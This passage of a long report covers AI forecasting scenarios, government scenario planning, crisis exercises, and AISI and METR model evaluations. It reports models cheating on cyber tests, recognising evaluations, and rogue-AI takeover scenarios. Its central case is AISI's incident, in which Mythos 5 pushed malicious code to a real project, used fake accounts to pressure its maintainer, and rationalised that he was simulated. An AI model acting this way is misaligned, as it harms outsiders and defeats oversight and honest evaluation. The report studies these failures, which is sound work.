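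The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions people were drawing from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that Anthropic may also have had more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. His more important objection is that METR studied the speed of AI research, and an AI that is superb at AI research might still be held up in other fields by how slowly data can be collected. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats the step from excelling at AI research to excelling in other fields as just another milestone. METR's report gave people who already doubted that assumption no reason to change their minds.

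### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in line with their interests. If no such story is possible, something is wrong with the policy.

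One of the group's examples is a law making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026 and events follow AI 2027. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and give up the lead. The law might have prevented some reckless product launches earlier in the story, but it doesn't change the ending because it hardly affects this decision. If a company loses control of a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to sue it, and if it stops, a company outside American law will overtake it.

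The example is persuasive about that future but offers little evidence about others. The group accepts that liability could work well if the main danger were people misusing AI, since courts would survive to award damages. Liability could also be a modest part of a larger package. Scenario scrutiny can easily become a way of showing that every policy fails in the tester's favourite scenario, and the debate should then be about whether that scenario is likely. The group welcomes that debate, which is better than debating whether liability sounds like a good idea.

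The strongest evidence for writing scenarios is that it helped the group find a mistake in its own plan. While drafting AI 2040, the group wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI could fully automate programming. They then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was cheating, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and gave verification a higher priority in their real recommendations.

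Passing the test is only a minimum. The group compares it to requiring a blueprint from a builder, who may still not deserve the contract. One reader, citing Donald Trump's tariffs, objected to the question about interests because governments often act out of pride or on a whim. The group answered that people in a scenario may behave irrationally, but the writer should explain why.

### AI 2040: Plan A

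The group spent most of a year on AI 2040, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast like AI 2027. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence for a decade. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *AI 2040*). Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the message as slowing down so that the world is ready, since people can't prevent superintelligence altogether.

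Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the rules the authors set themselves. America makes only good decisions, but everyone else follows their own interests and cheats if it pays. Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed a little to the scenario and is openly enthusiastic about it. By his account, the plan goes roughly like this:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips.
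2. They track down the chips that already exist, using sales records and the fact that a data centre drawing as much power as a city is hard to hide. The group expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors and monitoring equipment can see what the other is doing.
4. They let companies train better AI up to a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time.
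5. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep these in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them control of a few critical things, such as nuclear weapons, and then allow superintelligence.

Companies would also have to make their AI research public. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that this would let governments see what is happening and help dozens of companies around the world catch up, so that nobody could win a secret race. MIRI's draft treaty would instead forbid some of that research. Publishing research would also let anyone with hidden chips use it, but the AI Futures Project argues that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would still fall behind the public ones and would need more than ten years to become a serious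 threat.

That estimate is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence for longer. Another is that treaties break down. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the last major arms treaty between America and Russia, which expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and inspectors couldn't enforce the deal if a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI.

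Verification looks like the most practical part. The group thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, and that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add no more than 1% to the price of a new data centre. The economic part, which the case for the deal doesn't depend on, is much harder to believe. Each person receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and Alexander himself calls the middle of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy".

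AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided. The world could also avoid catastrophe in some other way, and the scenario includes alternatives. In Plan B, America can't get a deal, so it develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China down. Plan S is a shutdown, closer to what MIRI wants.

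The top of the 5–20% range seems generous, given how few politicians talk about superintelligence. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the launch post, similarly thought the authors had assumed that American leaders would see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, whereas most politicians see two unrelated ones. He also asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, which would be popular and has some basis in existing law. His comment is a good example of the scenario scrutiny that the authors asked other people to apply to their policies.

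### What Anthropic's delay achieves

People now use the forecasting model behind these scenarios to judge real decisions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to any particular incident.

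The AI Futures Project ran the decision through its forecasting model and published the result the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports the model's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but its researchers are still working. The training run can presumably use whatever they discover before it starts, so Anthropic should recover most of the lost time.

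Lifland compares this with a "waiting period", during which a company that has developed a new model may not use it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks until AI automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
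| 60–90-day waiting period for every improved model | about 2 months; 3.5–5 months |

Unlike a single late training run, a waiting period repeatedly interrupts the cycle in which each AI helps to build the next one, and the interruptions add up. The comparison is useful to a legislator, who might otherwise assume that a six-week delay must be worth more than a two-week one.

The precise numbers deserve less trust. They come from a revised version of a forecasting model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong, and Lifland says the ranges around the waiting-period estimates are wide. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has some motive to find that a company's voluntary measures achieve little, although it praises the waiting period. The estimate of two to three days also measures only delay, while Amodei's stated purpose was better security and alignment.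 If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models harder to steal, the wait could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous AI at all.

### Whether scenarios mislead their readers

A common objection to scenarios is that a vivid story seems more probable than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If five independent events each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easy it is to imagine. The AI Futures Project says that becoming too attached to one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method.

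The group's remedies are to write several scenarios, explain its confidence in supplements and recommend policies that would also work in other futures. These help careful readers but do little for everyone else. Newspapers reported 2027 as a firm prediction even though the authors had stated their uncertainty several times. The story also constrained the authors, who kept a date that was no longer their median because changing it was too much trouble. However, general warnings of disaster also influence readers, and they can't be checked as this scenario was a year later, when events were found to be running at 65% of the predicted pace.

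The lack of peer review is a fairer complaint about the forecasts than about the story, since there is no accepted way to peer-review fiction. More than 100 people commented on AI 2027 before publication, but the authors chose them and some saw only parts of it. After publication, an outside critic examined the forecasting model and argued that it was far less rigorous than it looked. Lifland first replied that the criticisms wouldn't move the group's overall median much, but later conceded that they might. In July 2025 he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

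A journal might not have done better, because reviewers rarely examine code line by line, and the corrections came within months. But almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, and few of them are likely to have come back to see a revised median. The group could have paid two or three hostile experts to check the forecasts before the launch, which would have added only a few weeks to more than a year of work.

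The scenarios' intended audience is also unclear. On one forum, a reader found much of AI 2040 too strange for people who work in ordinary politics, and wondered whether it was meant for those who would then persuade the politicians. Another guessed that politicians' staff read such documents. The authors evidently had policymakers in Washington in mind, because Alexander says they moved a discussion of how to auction galaxies out of the main text in case it put policymakers off. Yet they released a very long document without an executive summary because they thought the detail was the point, although their own essay on scenario scrutiny had already advised giving busy policymakers a clear list of the main ideas. An admiring reader wrote a summary for them. The website now has a summary page.

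## Preparing governments: scenario sets and crisis exercises

Governments can plan with several scenarios at once to avoid depending on one vivid story like AI 2027. Some also rehearse by giving officials an imaginary crisis and watching how they handle it. In June 2026 the British government published five scenarios for AI in 2030. Two weeks later the research organisation RAND reported on rehearsals with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The rehearsals showed that several plans were missing, but they couldn't show how likely the crisis was. There is little evidence that anyone has made those plans since.

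### How Britain built its five scenarios

People plan with scenarios when they don't trust forecasts. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes the method, points out that AI experts disagree widely, that their predictions change with the wording of the question, and that the forecasting website Metaculus had a worse record on AI than on other subjects. A planner can instead look for policies that would work in several plausible futures. Forecasts remain useful when a policy works in only some of these futures, because the planner then knows what to ask the forecasters.

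The British set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. It uses six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can predict with confidence:

- capability: how fast AI improves and where it overtakes people;
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries can build frontier models, and who gets to use them;
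- security: whether AI does what its operators intend, and how much harm criminals and hostile states can do with it;
- adoption: how widely people use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised;
- labour displacement: whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them;
- global cooperation: whether countries agree on common standards or drift towards conflict.

The team scored each one from 1 to 5 in every scenario. Scores of 1 and 5 are the extremes the team considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI considerably better than that of mid-2026.

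| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same score for capability, because progress slows after 2028 in both. The main difference is that in Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses adopt them because they are cheap, and some lay off staff. Criminals also favor them because their safeguards are easy to remove. Open Frontier therefore has a higher score for distribution, along with more adoption and displacement and less security.

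In the scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and Britain's allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, employers automate whatever they can, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Take-Off closely resembles AI 2027, and both include a leaked memo. The leading AI has picked up hidden goals in training, its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China, and it now controls critical systems. The Government Office for Science writes that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence, though the document isn't a statement of policy.

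The office first used this method in 2023, with five uncertainties. Taking only the two extremes of each gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The researchers checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to examine one by one. The office rewrote the earlier scenarios and added Augmented Growth, partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

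That was a reasonable decision, but it means the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely they are. One scenario in five ends with an AI out of control, but the office gives no likelihoods, so this doesn't mean it thinks the chance is 20%.

The set may also be too narrow at the fast end. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think something similar could well happen before 2028. They may be wrong, but scenarios meant to stretch officials' thinking should include one at least that fast.

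### Testing a policy against five futures

The office mainly uses the set to stress-test policies. Officials imagine carrying out a policy in each scenario and ask what would help or obstruct it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change to keep it working. Actions that prove useful in several scenarios are good candidates for starting now.

Suppose officials want to require companies to submit frontier models for government testing before release. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the rule would work fairly well because allied countries apply similar standards. In Open Frontier, many important developers are in China and their models are free to download, so the rule would miss much of the danger. In Take-Off, the leading AI is good at hiding its goals and might pass the test, and Britain gets access to it months after the American government does. The officials might keep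 the rule but also spend more to protect hospitals and power stations from cyberattacks, which would help in all three scenarios.

Officials can also work backwards from the future they want in 2030, listing the steps that would lead there and separating those Britain controls from those it can only influence. Another exercise is to add a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. In one of the office's examples, government checks on AI fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system across all its uses.

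The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It took advanced AI for granted, dropped the two slow scenarios, and asked what the other three would mean for patients, staff and the care system. Its team interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response. The case study explains this procedure well but doesn't name any policy the department changed as a result.

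### Speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its set around fewer questions. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They depend mainly on whether AI begins to automate its own development, making progress fast, and on whether one developer dominates or several compete.

In a scenario called Plateau, progress slows and the leading company stakes everything on a huge training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap, modestly capable AI spreads and society has time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks that model's safeguards, and ransomware soon overwhelms small companies and local governments. An official who reads both endings learns that a technical success could be worse for Europe than a failure,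 which is harder to see from a table of scores.

CFG's two questions are easier to remember than six, but more elaborate work went into them. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they mostly follow from what AI can do. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement restricting the most powerful AI.

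Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers shortened the list by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed unlikely to occur together. For example, they thought America and China were unlikely to start an all-out AI arms race if AI couldn't speed up research. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, so a few such judgements can eliminate most of the list. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types and asked outside experts for comments.

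CFG didn't choose its scenarios on plausibility alone. It left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense for planning, but it would mislead anyone who read the set as a survey of what might happen.

CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025. In one of them, Plateau, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR was reporting a speed-up at Anthropic at that time. A scenario isn't a forecast, so CFG didn't exactly get this wrong, but planners should now give Plateau less weight. Neither scenario set helps them decide how much weight it deserved originally.

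CFG's follow-up, *AI preparedness*, recommends policies that should help Europe whichever scenario occurs. They include paying AI experts in government nearly as much as companies do, creating special zones for data centres, and unifying the EU's capital markets. These may be good ideas, but European officials had wanted unified capital markets for years before superintelligence was a policy concern. A policy may therefore seem to work in every scenario because the people assessing it already favoured it.

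The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2021) wanted an exercise to help EU diplomats face a taboo subject, but found that the diplomats were already looking for an excuse to raise it. DGAP concluded that the more routinely policymakers use such exercises, the better they get at steering them towards their existing aims. Designers had tried to prevent this by making colleagues compete, but that also reinforced old biases.

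### A cyberattack in two turns

Participants in a tabletop exercise have to make decisions, so they find out quickly if nobody has the information or the authority to make them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three exercises that RAND ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

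In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and harming a national champion. In the second turn, another developer releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer now achieves little, because the criminals can switch to the new model.

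The officials ran into trouble in several places and said what they would have liked to have ready:

| Difficulty during the exercise | Preparation that officials wanted |
|---|---|
| They spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem | Thresholds for escalation, agreed in advance |
| Agencies didn't know how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't set priorities | Systematic reviews of cyberdefences |
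| They had to trust the developer's own account of the risk | Independent experts able to evaluate models |
| The developer decided what else to tell them | Regular reporting, with public funding and contracts as leverage |
| Broad warnings to the public were not much use | Specific advice for the people most exposed |
| International negotiations were too slow | Arrangements between countries that can start quickly |

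Some of these findings were more or less built into the scenario. The officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and concluded that they needed one. The AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercise, does this kind of assessment for the British government. The debate about whether there was a crisis is more informative, since officials with clear rules would have settled it quickly. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries, and it is better to have that argument before an attack.

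RAND runs a similar series in the United States, in which participants play members of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session that requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. An expert briefs 10 to 16 players on events set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on.

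Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran four exercises using Robot Insurgency, a scenario about losing control of AI. It opens after a cyberattack on drones, robots, self-driving cars and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories.

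The players' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They couldn't do both, so they wanted much faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised.

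All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but discovered that they didn't know how. They had no list of which machines were most at risk, and they doubted that the government could organise a shutdown. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of this equipment. Exercises reveal this kind of gap well because people tend to assume that somebody has a plan until they have to ask for it.

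Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants; the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had a single official among 12 players. The results therefore partly show what analysts think officials would need. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

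### Playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, unlike RAND's, someone plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He sat at a conference table with about a dozen people, including two playing the American president and his chief of staff and one representing the entire AI safety community.

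He first rolled dice to decide what the AI valued, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to control a real AI's values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI improved at the pace described in AI 2027 and everyone pursued their own character's goals.

A full session of the AI Futures Project's exercise can last six hours or more, compared with two for RAND's. The bigger difference is that RAND's players rehearse one government's meetings during one crisis and are all supposed to be on the same side. The AI Futures Project's players have conflicting aims, and they go through the whole period in which AI overtakes people. The exercise is also open to people who aren't officials. Anyone could book a ticket for a session that a Montreal group advertised as *AI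 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The game starts in January 2028 and has roles for China, the press and public, and a leading company's managers and safety team.

Adler notes that he isn't a superintelligence. His plans were probably worse than a real one's would be, so a human victory in the game is weak evidence that people would win in reality. A human defeat doesn't prove much either, because the organisers choose which goals the dice can produce. Other assumptions matter just as much. The humans won easily in a version where the American government was determined to negotiate a pause. When only China was that determined, the AIs won easily, because China had little to offer an America that was ahead and didn't want to stop.

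Comparing versions like this is probably the best use of the game. Two sessions suggest a reason why a pause might depend on America, though they can't establish that it does. Professional negotiators can judge whether the reason is sound.

### The companies' rehearsals

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, though they seem to focus mostly on its political effects. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October 2026 that they expected something major within six to 12 months.

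The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly and would find it difficult. The economy now depends heavily on data-centre construction, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The companies are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress. Their executives know that regulation can't pass at the moment, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after the first catastrophe.

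OpenAI confirmed only that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios", which it doesn't regard as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The claim that the companies are preparing for a revolt therefore comes from sources Curi doesn't name. It is believable because any large company would plan for a threat to its survival.

It also fits RAND's reason for running its American series. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on advanced AI to develop through crises more than through legislation passed in advance. MIRI is preparing for such a crisis with its draft treaty. In RAND's European exercises, officials depended on the developer for information about its model. If developers also have draft laws ready and have briefed members of Congress, governments without proposals of their own will be in a weak position.

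### Whether anyone acts on the results

A gap in a plan is worth knowing about even if the crisis in the exercise is far-fetched. A government that can't say who may order a power company to disconnect its systems has a problem whether the attacker is an AI, a criminal gang or a foreign army. But the exercise doesn't show how much money to spend on each threat. Rogue agents appeared in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because the script included them. RAND chose that danger because people often describe it as very large, but conceded that how it might arise was unclear.

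Exercises can provide some evidence about how people behave under pressure. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, on AI and nuclear weapons, calls on governments to fund experimental wargames for this purpose. An experiment would require running the same scenario many times and changing only one thing. RAND repeats its scenarios, but it made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs and the mix of players varied a lot, so it would be hard to explain why one group decided differently from another. RAND could give half its groups an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis and see whether they reach decisions sooner. That would test the first recommendation from the European exercises at little extra cost.

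It is harder to find out whether officials act differently afterwards, and there seems to be no public evidence that they do. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, which shows demand. Adler writes that his exercise changed how he thinks about AI risk, but he already worked on the subject. RAND's notetakers recorded what participants said they needed, but people may not act on what they say at the end of an alarming exercise.

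RAND could learn a lot by asking the three European governments, a year after the exercise, which of their six priorities they had acted on. If they had done nothing about any of them, RAND would know that two hours of role-play wasn't enough to get them to act. If they had set thresholds or hired evaluators, the exercise might not be the reason, because real cyberattacks by AI agents were in the news throughout the summer of 2026.

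## Testing new models: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

In RAND's crisis exercises, European officials had to rely on a developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped design those exercises, and the charity METR test models themselves, so they can give governments a separate assessment. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Four months earlier, one of AISI's tests had gone wrong, and an Anthropic model had tried to attack a real software project.

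### How a team tests a model

An evaluation team first needs access to a model. AISI, part of Britain's technology ministry, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with it voluntarily. Customers usually get a model with filters that block dangerous uses, but AISI can have them switched off to find out the most the model can do.

The team then chooses a threat and turns it into tasks. A threat such as "AI could help criminals hack companies" is too vague to test, so the testers work out what steps an attacker would have to take and build a setting in which a model can attempt those steps. The simplest cyber tasks ask the model to retrieve a protected piece of data. Harder ones use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to get through many machines in turn.

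During a run, the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated set of machines, where it issues commands, sees the results and decides what to try next. The testers decide how much computing power to allow, so a model may fail only because they stopped it too early. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how difficult a task agents can solve, and even how fast AI seems to be improving.

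Evaluators have to check whether a model's score reflects its ability. A model can score too high by cheating, which AISI has found in all its cyber capability evaluations, or too low by holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning before its release detected many cases of cheating, but also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

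Models are also getting better at recognising tests. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, covered 36 tests of what models can do and 19 tests of how well they behave. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake. A model that recognises a behaviour test may behave better than usual.

Finally, the testers and the company agree on what the public may see. When METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it.

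### The Zero Energy network

AISI's recent network tests have become obsolete quickly. Its earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

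AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyberattacks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no weaknesses in it. This makes it a better test of a real attacker's skills, because the model had to find a weakness that the builders didn't know about, with no assurance that one existed.

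AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models named in the title succeeded without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs:

| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth |
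| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even several times that cost would hardly deter a criminal.

A model that succeeds in all twelve runs could still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so its real rate on this network is probably above 78%. Because all twelve runs were on the same network, they don't show what share of real companies the model could break into.

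The test also had no active defenders, who in a well-run company might notice an intruder during those five hours and cut it off. A mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and the models' cyber safeguards were off, so a member of the public using the released version would have a harder time. Repeating the test with the mistake corrected and a team defending the network would be more useful than another dozen runs under the same conditions.

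Results from another evaluator suggest a large improvement, though a less sudden one than the table implies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones (compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol), 30% of the medium ones (compared with 15%) and 39% of the hard ones (compared with 17%). Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A pass-or-fail test on one network can make gradual improvement look sudden, because a model can go from always failing to always passing once it is good enough for that network.

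Under its own rules, OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The company couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and AISI's result supports a Critical rating for both models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. This is good advice whether or not defenders would have caught the models.

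### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models 122 times, asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had switched off the companies' filters, and had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems.

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

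AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, although the model sometimes misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the runs live. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

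It also wanted to know why Mythos 5 had done this. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The incident was mostly a misunderstanding if the model had good grounds for treating them as characters, but an alignment problem if it had evidence that they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the scenario. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then works from. The investigators took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then did two things with each edited summary:

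- they let the model continue, with another AI program inventing realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet;
- separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples, but 12% is a high failure rate for such a plain instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that people would normally put an order like this in the instructions, not in a summary.

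Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question the investigators asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

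Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so this is fairly good evidence for what the investigators call "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

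They suspect that Anthropic's training in good behaviour carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it also remarked more often that someone might be testing its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often. They tested it instead in a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, which they ran on eight models. AISI had already reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than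 earlier OpenAI models did.

This method will become less informative if models keep getting better at recognising simulations. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model outputs a statement that it is in a simulation, because some models do this in ordinary use too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

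AISI's network test measures whether a model can do one difficult task, while METR's time horizon is a more general measure of how difficult a task models can manage. The forecasters behind AI 2027 rely heavily on the time horizon, which a METR team introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers paid skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%.

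The curve has this form:

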